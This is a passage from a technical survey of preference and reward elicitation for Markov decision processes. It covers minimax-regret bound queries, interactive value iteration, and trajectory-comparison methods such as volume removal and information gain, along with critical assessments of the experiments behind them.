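Halve largest gap asks about the storeroom, which neither policy enters. Current solution asks whether the corridor's reward is at least −5. The rival policy uses the corridor and the robot's own policy avoids it, so the adversary sets the reward to 0, its highest possible value. If the answer is no, this limit falls to −5 and the rival's advantage falls by 8·5 = 40. If the answer is yes, the rival's advantage stays the same, but eight visits to the corridor can now reduce the robot's total reward by at most 40, instead of 80. A new policy that uses the corridor may therefore have a lower maximum regret than f.

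The loading bay shows that the rule is only a rough guide. Both policies collect its reward five times, so the reward cancels out of r·g − r·f whatever its value. The loading bay still scores 30, which could be higher than the score of a reward that the two policies collect a different number of times. In 2011, Regan and Boutilier described a version of the rule that weights each gap by f alone. That version would select the loading bay for a question, not the corridor, because the robot's current policy never enters the corridor.

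Neither rule calculates how much an answer would reduce minimax regret, and neither accounts for questions after the next one. Regan and Boutilier chose the rules because they are very easy to compute.

### Two questions about the routes

The running example has only one unknown number, t, so every question under both rules is about t, and only the midpoint matters. Asking whether t is at least 0.5 means asking whether a unit of time matters at least as much as a unit of intrusion. With 0.75, the question is whether it matters at least three times as much.

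The user's true weight is t = 0.8. The robot asks whether t is at least 0.5 and then whether it is at least 0.75, and the user says yes both times. The maximum regret of each route changes as follows.

| What the robot knows | A | B | C | Minimax regret over single routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t is between 0 and 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| t is between 0.5 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| t is between 0.75 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

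After the first answer, the robot switches from B to A, which is at most 1 worse than the best route. If it may choose at random, it can reduce this to 2/3 by taking A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. After the second answer, A is the best route for every remaining value of t, so the robot stops, although it knows only that t lies in [0.75, 1].

The midpoint is not always the best place to cut. Route A becomes better than B at t = 2/3, so the single question "is t at least 2/3?" would have been enough for this user. The midpoint rule always halves the range but does not account for where the best route changes.

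Stopping early also has a drawback if circumstances change. Suppose a new door opens up a route that takes 1 unit of time and has an intrusion of 13. This route costs 13 − 12t, which is less than A's cost of 8 − 6t if t is above 5/6. The robot never found out whether t is above 5/6, because it made no difference at the time, so it has to question the user again. The user's earlier answers are still valid, but they were only enough to choose among the original three routes.

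### The experiments of 2009

Regan and Boutilier first tested the rules on 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. Each action could lead to only a few states, and γ was 0.95. They drew a true reward for every state-action pair from a fixed interval and then drew random limits for that reward. Together, these limits defined a box of feasible rewards.

Regan and Boutilier compared four procedures, which combined two ways of choosing a policy (minimax regret or maximin) with two ways of choosing questions (halve largest gap or current solution). In the maximin version of current solution, the weights are the frequencies of the maximin policy. After each answer, they measured the policy's worst-case value, its maximum regret and its true regret, which is the loss under the true reward. A program in use could not calculate the true regret, but they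 could because they had set the true rewards themselves.

The combination of minimax regret and current solution did very well on all three measures. On average, it reached a minimax regret of zero after fewer than 100 questions, or fewer than two per unknown reward. Its policies were close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, so the rest were needed mainly to prove that the policy was good. That proof matters to a user who wants a guarantee, but less to one who would rather answer fewer questions.

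The program learned surprisingly little about the reward function. At the end, the intervals for the 50 rewards still had 67.8% of their original total length. Halve largest gap reduced the total to 15.6%, but it reduced regret more slowly. With current solution, the program asked no questions about most of the 1,000 state-action pairs in the 20 MDPs. It asked up to eight questions about a small number of pairs, and eight halvings shrink an interval to 1/256 of its original length.

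The combination of minimax regret and current solution also achieved a better worst-case value than the procedures designed to maximise that value, except in the earliest stages. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to the combination's questions, which reduced the uncertainty where it mattered most. How good a policy is after 50 answers therefore depends on what the program asked as well as on how it chooses a policy. However, maximin was much quicker to compute, since it needs only two linear programs.

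The second test was the computing centre with two servers and 900 state-action pairs. Minimax regret and true regret both fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which is less than a quarter of a question per pair. On average the program asked about 106.5 different pairs, or 12% of them. When it used maximin to choose policies and to weight the gaps, its questions covered just over 68% of the pairs. Regan and Boutilier used the linear relaxation here, which can underestimate minimax regret, so the low minimax regret doesn't prove that the policy was nearly optimal. The low true regret is better evidence because it is calculated from the true reward, without the relaxation.

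The comparison with 900 pairs makes the method look better than it should, though. The reward for a state-action pair in this problem is the sum of the two servers' utilities minus the cost of taking resources away from them. Each server has four possible amounts of resource and three levels of demand, so its utility function consists of only 12 numbers, or 24 for both servers. Regan and Boutilier nevertheless represented the uncertainty as a box, as they had for the random MDPs. If the program had spread its 200 questions evenly over the 24 utilities, it could have asked eight about each, enough to shrink every interval to 1/256 of its original length.

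In all these experiments, a program answered the questions by looking up the true reward, so every answer was correct. The experiments measure how much information the method needs when answers are exact, but they do not test whether people can give such answers.

### Additive rewards and local questions

Neither server alone could have answered the questions in the second test, because each can report only its own utility for a given amount of resource, whereas the reward for a state-action pair depends on both servers. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (2011), Regan and Boutilier developed ways to choose questions when the reward is a sum of separate parts, along with exact and approximate algorithms for finding a robust policy. They tested these on the computing centre and on the system that assists people with dementia.

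The idea comes from utility theory. Boutilier's lecture slides give the example of a car buyer who cares about colour, body type and engine power. Each attribute has a local value function that runs from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, and a scaling factor for how much it counts. The scaling factors are 0.2 for colour, 0.3 for body type and 0.5 for power. A red two-door car with 280 horsepower has the best colour and body type, and its power has a local value of 0.7, so its utility is 0.2·1 + 0.3·1 + 0.5·0.7 = 0.85.

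An analyst can find the 0.7 with a gamble that involves only engine power. With all other attributes held fixed, the buyer chooses between a certain 280 horsepower and a gamble that yields either 350 (the best option) or 150 (the worst). If the buyer is indifferent when the chance of 350 is 70%, the local value of 280 horsepower is 0.7. The question is local because the buyer doesn't have to think about colour or doors.

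The scaling factors require questions about whole cars, but only a few. To find the factor for power, the analyst compares a car that has the best engine and the worst of everything else with a gamble between the best and worst possible cars. Three colours, four body types and three engines make 36 possible cars. An analyst who assesses whole cars needs 34 numbers, because the best and worst cars define the scale. With an additive utility function, the analyst needs only four local values and two scaling factors, since the third factor follows from the requirement that they add up to 1.

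This works only if the buyer's preferences are additive, which requires that the value the buyer places on one attribute doesn't depend on the others. A buyer who wants red only on a fast car does not meet that condition.

Additive rewards save even more in an MDP because the same few numbers recur in a great many states. In the assistive-technology task, the person has to complete 14 steps, and the reward has four parts:

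r = goal + progress + delay + prompt.

The goal part is a large reward for finishing the task, and the progress part is a small reward for reaching the next step. The delay part is a small penalty for taking a long time over a step, and the prompt part is a penalty for the system's action. Regan and Boutilier report 3,012 state-action pairs but only 12 unknown numbers, which they expect a caregiver to supply. If a caregiver says that the penalty for the most intrusive prompt is at least 5, that bound applies in every state where the system might use the prompt.

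When the list of policies changed as answers came in, the program found the optimal policy after about 60 bound queries, or five per unknown number. This was more per number than in the random MDPs of 2009, presumably because each number affects the reward in many states and so must be known more precisely. The program could stop much earlier if a worse guarantee were acceptable, since about 12 questions reduced the bound on regret to 20% of its starting value. With a fixed list of policies, the same reduction took almost 35 questions.

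Regan and Boutilier set up this task the same way as their random MDPs, with intervals around randomly chosen true rewards, and they report no trial with caregivers.

### Comparing collections of rewards

Regan and Boutilier (2009, 2011) suggested that users might find it easier to compare two courses of action if they saw a summary of each that counted the events affecting the reward. Weng and Zanuttini built a method around such questions in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (2013). They assume that the designer can rank the possible rewards from worst to best but doesn't know their values. When the program can't tell which of two sequences of rewards is better, a tutor, who serves as the oracle, compares them.

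Suppose that on each trip the robot blocks a corridor (reward r₁), arrives late (r₂) or arrives on time (r₃). The designer knows that r₁ < r₂ < r₃ and can set r₁ = 0 and r₃ = 1 without changing which policy is best, so only r₂ is unknown. The tutor might have to say whether one blocked corridor and one punctual arrival are at least as good as two late arrivals. If the tutor says yes, then r₁ + r₃ ≥ 2r₂, so r₂ is at most 1/2.

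The method is a version of value iteration, a standard algorithm for solving MDPs. Ordinary value iteration starts by giving every state a value of zero. In each round, it calculates the immediate reward of each action in each state plus the discounted value of the states that follow. The highest result for each state becomes that state's new value. The algorithm stops when the values hardly change from one round to the next.

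Without numerical rewards, the program can't calculate these values. It records how often each kind of reward occurs instead, so that the value of an action becomes a list of expected discounted counts, such as 0.9 blocked corridors, 2.1 late arrivals and 3.4 punctual ones. Multiplying each count by its reward and adding up the results would give the usual value. When the program has to choose between two actions, it compares their lists in up to three stages:

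1. It checks whether one list is better for any rewards in the given order. This is the case if, for every level of reward, that list has at least as many rewards of that level or higher as the other list.
2. If neither list passes this test, the program uses the tutor's earlier answers. A linear program finds the smallest possible value of (v − v′)·r over all feasible rewards, where v and v′ are the two lists. If the result is not negative, v is at least as good as v′.
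3. If this doesn't settle the matter in either direction, it asks the tutor, and the answer becomes a new linear constraint on the rewards.

Once the tutor's answer establishes that r₂ is at most 1/2, for example, the program can deduce that two punctual arrivals and one blocked corridor are better than three late arrivals, because the first collection is worth 2 and the second at most 1.5. Before the answer, the second could have been worth up to 3.

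Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions the program asks before finding an optimal policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. This is plausible because the program asks at most one question per comparison and makes a limited number of comparisons in each round. With 90 states and 10 actions, choosing the best action in every state takes 9·90 = 810 comparisons per round. If γ is 0.95, a change in value of 1 shrinks to less than a thousandth after 135 rounds, so there could be more than 100,000 comparisons in total. The program asks far fewer questions than that, because it can settle most comparisons using the order of the rewards or earlier answers.

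Interactive value iteration also avoids calculating minimax regret, which is NP-hard. But it doesn't by itself bound the user's loss if they stop answering halfway through. The program needs the answers to continue its calculation, whereas Regan and Boutilier's program has a policy with a known maximum regret after every answer.

The original algorithm asks a question as soon as it meets two lists that it can't compare. In *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015) made three changes to this algorithm. The first was to delay the questions until the program has calculated the lists for all the actions. If a third action turns out to be better than the first two, there is no need to ask which of those two is better.

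They also reordered the questions to put first those whose answers were likely to settle many other comparisons. Their most successful method was to draw 5,000 random reward functions from the feasible set and choose the question on which these were most evenly divided. If half of them rank one list higher and half the other, either answer removes about half of the set.

Finally, the program may risk small mistakes in the early rounds. It may discard a list without asking the tutor if that list could be better than its rival by only a small margin, which shrinks exponentially from round to round. The values from the early rounds are crude, and later rounds can correct them. By then, the tutor's other answers may have made the question unnecessary.

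Gilbert and colleagues tested the changes on versions of the two problems Regan and Boutilier used. The table gives the average number of questions over 20 runs, with each row adding one change to the row above.

| Version | Computing centre | Assistive technology |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| Delayed questions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Better order of questions | 86.9 | 77.85 |
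| Small early mistakes allowed | 66.3 | 71.2 |

On random MDPs with 300 states, five actions and ten levels of reward, the changes reduced the number of questions from about 120 to about 40. The number of reward levels affected this count much more than the number of states did. This agrees with Regan and Boutilier's finding that the number of nondominated policies depends mainly on how many unknown numbers the reward contains. In a preliminary test with 50 states, Gilbert and colleagues delayed the questions over three full rounds and needed only about 25. However, the number of lists the program has to keep can grow very rapidly if it waits this long, a problem they had not yet solved.

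The difference between the 66.3 questions here and the 200 in Regan and Boutilier's test doesn't establish that comparisons are three times as efficient as bound queries, because the tests were set up differently. Gilbert and colleagues generated their own transition probabilities and rewards, and their program had the order of all the rewards from the start. Regan and Boutilier's program started with separate limits for each reward and used a different stopping rule. For the assistive-technology task, the counts are similar, with 71.2 comparisons against about 60 bound queries.

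Later researchers also varied the timing of the questions. Benabbou and Perny, in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences Under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, assume an additive utility function and ask questions while working backwards from the last decision to the first, with guarantees on the quality of the result. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, first work out which lists of counts could be optimal for some reward and only then use the user's preferences to choose among them. The user does not have to wait for calculations between questions, but their program may have to find many lists that the first few answers would have ruled out.

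### Are numerical questions too hard?

Gilbert and colleagues object that bound queries "can be cognitively difficult to answer" and consider comparisons much less demanding. The objection is persuasive if the program directly asks a warehouse manager whether blocking a corridor has a reward of at least −12, because the manager has no experience of rewards in these units and may well guess.

It is weaker if the program uses a standard gamble, because then the manager also compares two things. The tutor's and the manager's answers can even give the same information. When the tutor compares two late arrivals with one blocked corridor and one punctual arrival, the answer shows whether r₂ is at most 1/2. So does the manager's choice between a late arrival for certain and an equal chance of a blocked corridor or a punctual arrival. With only three levels of reward, every question in interactive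 value iteration is equivalent to a bound query about r₂.

Nor do the comparisons remain as simple as this example. The program's lists contain discounted expected counts, which are rarely whole numbers and add up to nearly 20 in later rounds if γ is 0.95. The tutor might have to compare these two:

| | Blocked corridors | Late arrivals | Punctual arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 3.1 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
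| Second list | 4.0 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

The program can simplify the question by removing what the lists have in common. The tutor then has to decide whether 2.2 late arrivals are better than 0.9 blocked corridors and 1.3 punctual arrivals, which is the same as deciding whether r₂ is at least 0.59. Few people would find this easier than a gamble. With ten levels of reward, even the simplified lists could have ten entries. *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (2021), a theoretical study of learning from comparisons of several items at once, warns that larger comparisons could make human answers biased and noisy.

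Gambles yield the correct reward only if people weigh outcomes by their stated probabilities. The thesis *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* cites strong psychological evidence that people may systematically fail to do this. It shows that the standard way of eliciting utilities can be incompatible with cumulative prospect theory, a model that better describes people's decisions about risks. Suppose that the true reward for blocking the corridor is −14 and the manager treats a 60% chance of an uneventful trip as if it were 50%. The gamble then seems worth −15 instead of −12. The manager prefers the blocked corridor, and the program wrongly concludes that its reward is at least −12. Repeating the question would not help, since the manager would make the same mistake again.

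Comparisons of collections avoid this distortion if the tutor treats the counted events as certain to happen. But the counts are averages over uncertain outcomes, with later events discounted, so such a tutor may be judging something other than what the policy will do. A designer therefore has to choose between questions that require people to judge probabilities correctly and questions that require them to add up many different events.

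Experiments with people could show which kind of question they answer more accurately, but neither side's query counts come from such experiments. Gilbert and colleagues, like Regan and Boutilier, generated the rewards at random, so their counts don't measure how hard the questions are. The counts support only the claim that both kinds of question can lead to an optimal policy in well under a hundred answers on small problems where those answers are always right. Answering 60 or 70 questions about gambles or comparisons of long lists would still be a great deal of work for a person.

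## Comparing trajectories to narrow down the weights

A user who watches two trajectories and says which is better doesn't have to judge gambles or add up long lists of events. But the program's task becomes harder, because each answer provides at most one bit of information and the program has to generate both trajectories before each comparison.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, worked on this problem because they wanted to train swarms of robots. An expert can rarely say what each robot in a swarm should do but can judge how the swarm behaves. Their program shows the expert one new trajectory at a time and asks whether it is better than the best one so far. It looks for the trajectory ξ with the highest expected utility of selection:

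EUS(ξ) = E[max(w·φ(ξ), w·φ(ξ*))].

Here ξ* is the best trajectory so far, and E is the average over all weights w consistent with the earlier answers. The formula contains a maximum because the expert keeps the better trajectory.

Suppose that t in the running example is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and that route A is the best so far. A costs 6.8, 5 and 3.2 for these three values. If the program proposes B, which always costs 4, the user ends up with a cost of 4, 4 or 3.2, an average of 3.73. If it proposes C, the user ends up with 3.2, 5 or 3.2, an average of 3.8. The program therefore proposes B.

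With many features, this average is too slow to compute. Akrour and colleagues' program approximates it with two weight vectors, one typical of the weights that favour the new trajectory and one typical of the rest. In two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a mountain and setting doses for a cancer patient, it needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which had an expert's demonstration from the start. In both tasks, the expert was a computer program.

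Akrour and colleagues wanted an accurate reward function only as a means to a good policy, whereas Sadigh and colleagues (2017) set out to learn the weights themselves.

### From an answer to a distribution over weights

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh's 2017 doctoral thesis, describes the method in full. The reward is linear in the features, and only the proportions of the weights affect preferences, so the method uses only weight vectors with a length of at most 1. These vectors form a ball around zero, and at the start every point in the ball is equally likely.

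The program shows the user trajectories ξ₁ and ξ₂. Let ψ = φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂) be the difference between their features, so that w·ψ is the difference between their rewards. The answer I is +1 if the user prefers ξ₁ and −1 if the user prefers ξ₂. The answer model is again the softmax model, a logistic function when there are two options:

p(I|w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−I·(w·ψ))).

The program then updates its distribution with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each w by p(I|w) and rescaling the results so they sum to 1.

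In the running example, the weights on time and intrusion are −t and −(1−t), and the feature difference between A and C is (−6, 6), so the difference in reward is 12t − 6. If t is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and the user prefers A to C, the update is as follows.

| t | Reward of A minus reward of C | Probability of preferring A | Probability of t after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −3.6 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
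| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

If the user then also prefers A to B, the three probabilities become 0.002, 0.17 and 0.83. None ever reaches zero, so later answers can correct for a mistaken one.

The length of w affects how consistent the user's answers are under the model. Halving all the weights reduces the difference from 3.6 to 1.8 and the probability from 97% to 86%. The program therefore learns something about the user's consistency along with the weights.

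It can't list every point in the ball, so it uses a random sample of weight vectors. Sampling is practical because the distribution is log-concave. This means its logarithm never curves upwards, so the distribution can't have several separate peaks. The uniform distribution on the ball and the logistic function are both log-concave. Multiplying two log-concave functions adds their logarithms, so the distribution stays log-concave after every update.

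The program draws the sample with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk through the ball. The algorithm proposes a small step from the current point, always takes it if the new point is more probable, and sometimes takes it if the new point is less probable. The algorithm uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so it can skip the rescaling in Bayes' rule.

The walk works best if it starts at the peak of the distribution, but with the logistic function the program would have to solve an optimisation problem to find the peak. Sadigh avoids this by substituting a simpler function:

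f(w) = min(1, exp(I·(w·ψ))).

The substitute for the logistic function leaves the probability of any w that agrees with the answer unchanged and sharply reduces the probability of any w that contradicts it. It is also log-concave and always reaches its maximum of 1 at w = 0, so the walk can start there. However, it is less informative than the logistic function. After the user prefers A to C, it gives t = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 probabilities of 0.01, 0.49 and 0.49. This makes t = 0.2 unlikely but doesn't reflect that 0.8 explains the answer better than 0.5.

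### Choosing a query by volume removal

By "volume", Sadigh means the total probability over all weights before rescaling. An answer I multiplies the probability of each w by p(I|w), which removes a fraction 1 − p(I|w) of it. The program doesn't know which answer the user will give, so it looks for the query that removes the most volume in the worse of the two cases:

max over ψ of min{ E[1 − p(+1|w)], E[1 − p(−1|w)] }.

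Averaged over the three equally likely values of t, the probability that the user prefers A to C is 0.5, so either answer removes half of the volume. The average for preferring A to B is 0.34, so the answer "B" would remove only 0.34 of the volume. The program therefore asks about A and C. In general, under the logistic model, a query scores highest when the program assigns equal probability to its two answers.

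In the running example, the program can choose from three routes. A program that learns how someone wants a car to drive has no such list of trajectories, so it must build them. Each query consists of a starting position, the movements of another car on the road, and two sequences of steering and acceleration for the user's car. Both trajectories share the starting position and the other car's movements, so the user judges only the driving.

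Many feature differences ψ would be informative, but no car could produce them. Sadigh's program therefore searches over the controls instead of ψ. The controls determine the trajectories, which determine the features, which in turn determine the average volume removed across the sampled weights. Each step is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a slight change in steering would affect that average and adjust the controls accordingly. This search finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest one.

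### The convergence bound

The program picks each query without planning later ones, but Sadigh proves that if the best possible strategy removes a certain volume in k queries, the program removes at least 1 − ε times that volume in k·ln(1/ε) queries. For example, if the best strategy takes 20 queries, the program needs at most 60 to remove 95% as much volume and at most 93 to remove 99% as much.

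The proof relies on diminishing returns. Asking a query later is never expected to remove more volume than asking it now. So at least one query in the best strategy would close 1/k of the remaining gap, and the program's own choice does at least as well. After l queries, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ˡ of its original size, which is less than exp(−l/k). Setting l to k·ln(1/ε) makes this last bound equal to ε.

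The theorem about diminishing returns concerns the expected volume removed, while the program maximises the volume removed in the worse case. If p is the probability of one answer, the expected volume removed is 2p(1−p), and the volume removed in the worse case is the smaller of p and 1−p. Both are highest for the query with p closest to 1/2, so the program would choose the same query under either objective.

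The bound holds only if the user's answers follow the logistic model and the program uses that model for its updates. It also doesn't account for errors from sampling the weights or from stopping at a local maximum. Sadigh's program doesn't meet these conditions exactly, since it updates with the simpler function and searches for a local maximum. Even when the conditions hold, the best strategy can only use trajectories the car can follow, and these may reveal little about the weights.

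### Driving simulations and the first user study

Sadigh tested the method on a simulated road with two cars. The reward had five features, which measured how well the car stayed on the road, kept to its lane, kept up its speed, pointed along the road and avoided the other car. A simulated user compared trajectories using hidden true weights. After each answer, Sadigh measured the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the true ones. This average is 0 at the start and 1 if all the sampled weights point in the same direction as the true ones.

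Sadigh's method was compared with two other programs. A "non-active" program drew two weight vectors from the current distribution, picked a random traffic situation, and showed the user the best trajectory for each vector. A "non-synthesis" program used volume removal to choose queries from a fixed sample instead of building them. Sadigh's method aligned significantly better than both (p < 0.0001 in each case). These tests used 2,000 pairs of measurements, presumably taken after successive queries in the same runs. Such measurements are not independent, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

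Sadigh also tried querying feature differences directly, without finding trajectories that produce them. Volume removal was still better than the non-active choice, but building queries was no longer better than taking them from the fixed sample. Building queries therefore seems to help because drivable trajectories that differ in a useful way are hard to find.

In the user study, each participant answered 10 queries. The program began with a reference distribution over the weights instead of a uniform one and adapted it to each person. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate trajectories that were optimal for the learned weights, for slightly altered weights and for heavily altered weights. They preferred the trajectory based on the learned weights, but the program learned very similar weights for most of them. Sadigh concludes that the study doesn't yet show that people can use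 the method to personalise a car, and blames the choice of features and the simulator. The common starting point and the small number of queries may also have contributed.

### Asking in batches

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) found that sampling the weights and building a new pair of trajectories took an average of 79 seconds per query for the driving task, so someone who answers 150 queries spends over three hours waiting. They reduced the wait by choosing ten queries at a time.

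Their program generates 500,000 random pairs of trajectories in advance and computes the feature difference for each pair. Before each batch, it scores all the pairs by how uncertain the user's answer is, which ranks them in the same order as volume removal under the logistic model. The ten highest-scoring pairs are often nearly the same question, so Bıyık and Sadigh tried three ways of choosing ten varied pairs from the top 200. One sorts the pairs into ten clusters and takes the most central pair of each. Another does the same but uses only pairs on the outer boundary of the 200. The third, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and discards the one with the lower score until ten remain.

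| Task | One query at a time | Successive elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 seconds per query | 5.5 seconds per query |
| Landing a spacecraft | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Mountain car | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimming robot | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Tossing a ball | 149.3 | 3.9 |

Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the batch program selects from ready-made trajectories while the older program builds new ones. They argue that the older program would still be slow even with ready-made trajectories, because it has to sample the weights again after every answer.

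Batching is faster, but the program must choose the tenth query in a batch without using the first nine answers. For batches of size b, the convergence bound is b times weaker, at b·ln(1/ε) times as many queries. In the earlier example, with batches of ten, the program might need 600 queries instead of 60 to remove 95% as much volume. This is very pessimistic, because the proof assumes that only one query in each batch removes any volume. Bıyık and Sadigh proved the bound for successive elimination and for the rule that takes the ten highest scores.

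In a simple linear system with simulated, noisy users, asking one query at a time required the fewest answers. Successive elimination came next, and taking the ten highest-scoring queries was the worst of the batch methods, though still better than random queries. But in the spacecraft and ball-tossing tasks, the program that built its queries one at a time learned poorly. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its search got stuck at poor local maxima, which picking from a large sample avoids. So building queries from scratch is not always better, despite the 2017 driving results.

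Bıyık and Sadigh also had 10 people answer 150 queries chosen by successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, and about 100 for reasonable ball-tossing. As in the 2017 study, most people's driving preferences were alike, which Bıyık and Sadigh attribute to most people wanting a car to drive normally. Of the two exceptions, one person preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. In the ball-tossing task, some people didn't know how to judge a throw that landed between the two baskets, and the estimates of their weights remained much less certain.

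*Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) replaces these rules with a probability model that favours varied sets of queries. One version always includes the query with the highest expected volume removal and then fills the rest of the batch.

### Comparing a trajectory with itself

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in volume removal. Suppose the program asks the user to compare route A with route A. The logistic model gives each answer a probability of 1/2, whatever the weights are, so either answer removes half of the volume. No query can guarantee removing more, because the fractions removed by the two answers add up to 1. Yet either answer halves the probability of every weight vector, so rescaling restores the original distribution. The program would therefore learn nothing from twenty such questions, even though they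 would remove 99.9999% of the volume.

This also undermines the convergence bound, which only concerns volume, so a program could satisfy it without learning anything about the user. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal works in practice because the imperfect search usually stops at a lower maximum, where the two trajectories differ and the answer is informative.

Nearly identical trajectories can also score highly. In one of their examples, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be best. Volume removal might lead the robot to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but few people could see the difference between the two.

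The objection doesn't apply to the simpler function from 2017, min(1, exp(I·(w·ψ))). If the two trajectories are identical, ψ is zero and the function equals 1 for every w, so neither answer removes any volume and the query ranks last. Queries with small feature differences remove little volume, so this function favours trajectories that differ clearly. The proof by Bıyık and colleagues assumes that the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The simpler function's values for the two answers add up to more than 1, and to 2 for identical trajectories, so they aren't true probabilities.

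It is less clear whether this protected the 2017 program. Sadigh uses the same symbol for the function in the updates and in the query scores, which suggests the program used the simpler function for both. But Bıyık and Sadigh describe the simpler function only as a way to speed up sampling. If the program scored queries with the logistic function, the objection applies in full. If it used the simpler one, it avoided the objection but did not meet the conditions of the convergence bound. The objection also applies to the batch program if it used logistic probabilities for its scores, because uncertainty about the answer is also greatest when the trajectories are identical.

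### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing the query with the highest information gain instead. It depends on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If one answer has probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p),

which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 if the answer is certain. The expected information gain of a query is

H(average of p(+1|w) over w) − average of H(p(+1|w)) over w.

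The first term is the program's uncertainty about the user's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the program had the user's weights, and it is large when the user finds the choice difficult. A good query therefore has an answer that the program can't predict but the user can give with confidence.

For A against C, the first term is 1 bit because the program assigns both answers equal probability. A user with t = 0.2 or 0.8 is almost certain of the answer, with an entropy of 0.18 bits, while a user with t = 0.5 is indifferent, with an entropy of 1 bit. The average entropy is 0.45 bits, so the information gain is 0.55 bits. For A against A, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The following table compares the criteria for four queries.

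| Query | Volume removed in the worse case, logistic | Volume removed in the worse case, simpler function | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.55 bits |
| A or B | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.24 bits |
| B or C | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.24 bits |
| A or A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |

Information gain and the criterion of Akrour and colleagues can lead to different queries. If A is the best route so far, their program proposes B because the user can then expect a lower cost. A program that maximises information gain instead compares A with C because the answer gives more information about t.

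Information gain takes about as long to compute as volume removal, and Bıyık and colleagues prove a similar bound for it. If the program chooses from a finite set of queries and sampling errors are ignored, then with ln(1/ε) times as many queries as the best sequence, it gains at least 1 − ε times as much information. However, the proof relies on a theorem about choosing a fixed set of queries, and the program chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. The bound therefore doesn't show that the program does nearly as well as the best strategy that adapts to the answers.

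A designer can also let the user say that the two trajectories are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues model this option with a parameter δ, the smallest difference in reward that a user notices. They report that the option improves volume removal because comparing a trajectory with itself is no longer the best possible query. But in the running example, with δ = 1, the value they used, comparing A with itself still removes slightly more expected volume than comparing A with C (0.642 compared with 0.637).

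### Are the questions easier to answer?

Bıyık and colleagues first compared information gain with volume removal using 100 simulated users in each of four tasks: the linear system, driving, ball-tossing, and reaching past obstacles with a Fetch robot. The program learned the weights faster with information gain in all four, whether or not users could answer "about equal". Users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially to the early queries, and slightly fewer than with random queries. The simulated users followed the same answer model that the program used to choose its queries, so these results show that the method works when the model is right.

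They then recruited 15 people for the driving and ball-tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

People rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart, while information gain avoided this. The difference was significant for driving and ball-tossing. At the end of those two tasks, people also compared the best trajectory under each method's learned weights, and they significantly preferred the one from information gain. Bıyık and colleagues skipped this comparison for the Fetch robot because computing the best trajectories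 would have taken too long.

These results are good evidence that the questions felt easier, but only indirect evidence that people answered them more accurately, since nobody knew their true weights. Bıyık and colleagues had also asked participants to rank the features first, to encourage consistent answers. People who had not thought about the features beforehand might have found both kinds of question harder. The results also can't show how the 2017 program would have compared if it scored its queries with the simpler function, because the flaw Bıyık and colleagues describe depends on a true answer model.

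Later work by the same research group kept both volume removal and information gain. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also finds that choosing questions by information gain leads to faster learning, even when users can answer "about equal". *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) still treats volume removal as usable and combines it with demonstrations. The program should process the demonstrations before it chooses comparisons, so that it doesn't ask about what the demonstrations already show.

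A program can calculate information gain from any collection of candidate reward functions, given the probability of each answer under each candidate, so the method doesn't require trajectories or a linear reward. For example, the options could be two texts written by a language model, and the candidates could be several reward models trained on earlier comparisons. A pair of texts would be worth showing to a person if some reward models rated the first text much higher and others rated the second much higher, but not if every model rated them as equal. Finding suitable candidates would be harder than in the driving task, because the distribution over a neural network's parameters is generally not log-concave.

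### When to stop asking

Sadigh's program asks a fixed number of queries. Bıyık and colleagues instead give each query a penalty, measured in bits, for the user's time or effort. Their program asks the query with the highest information gain minus penalty, and stops when even the highest value is negative. In their simulations, a query had a smaller penalty if its two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, because such a comparison may be easier to understand. The program stopped close to the best moment in all four tasks.

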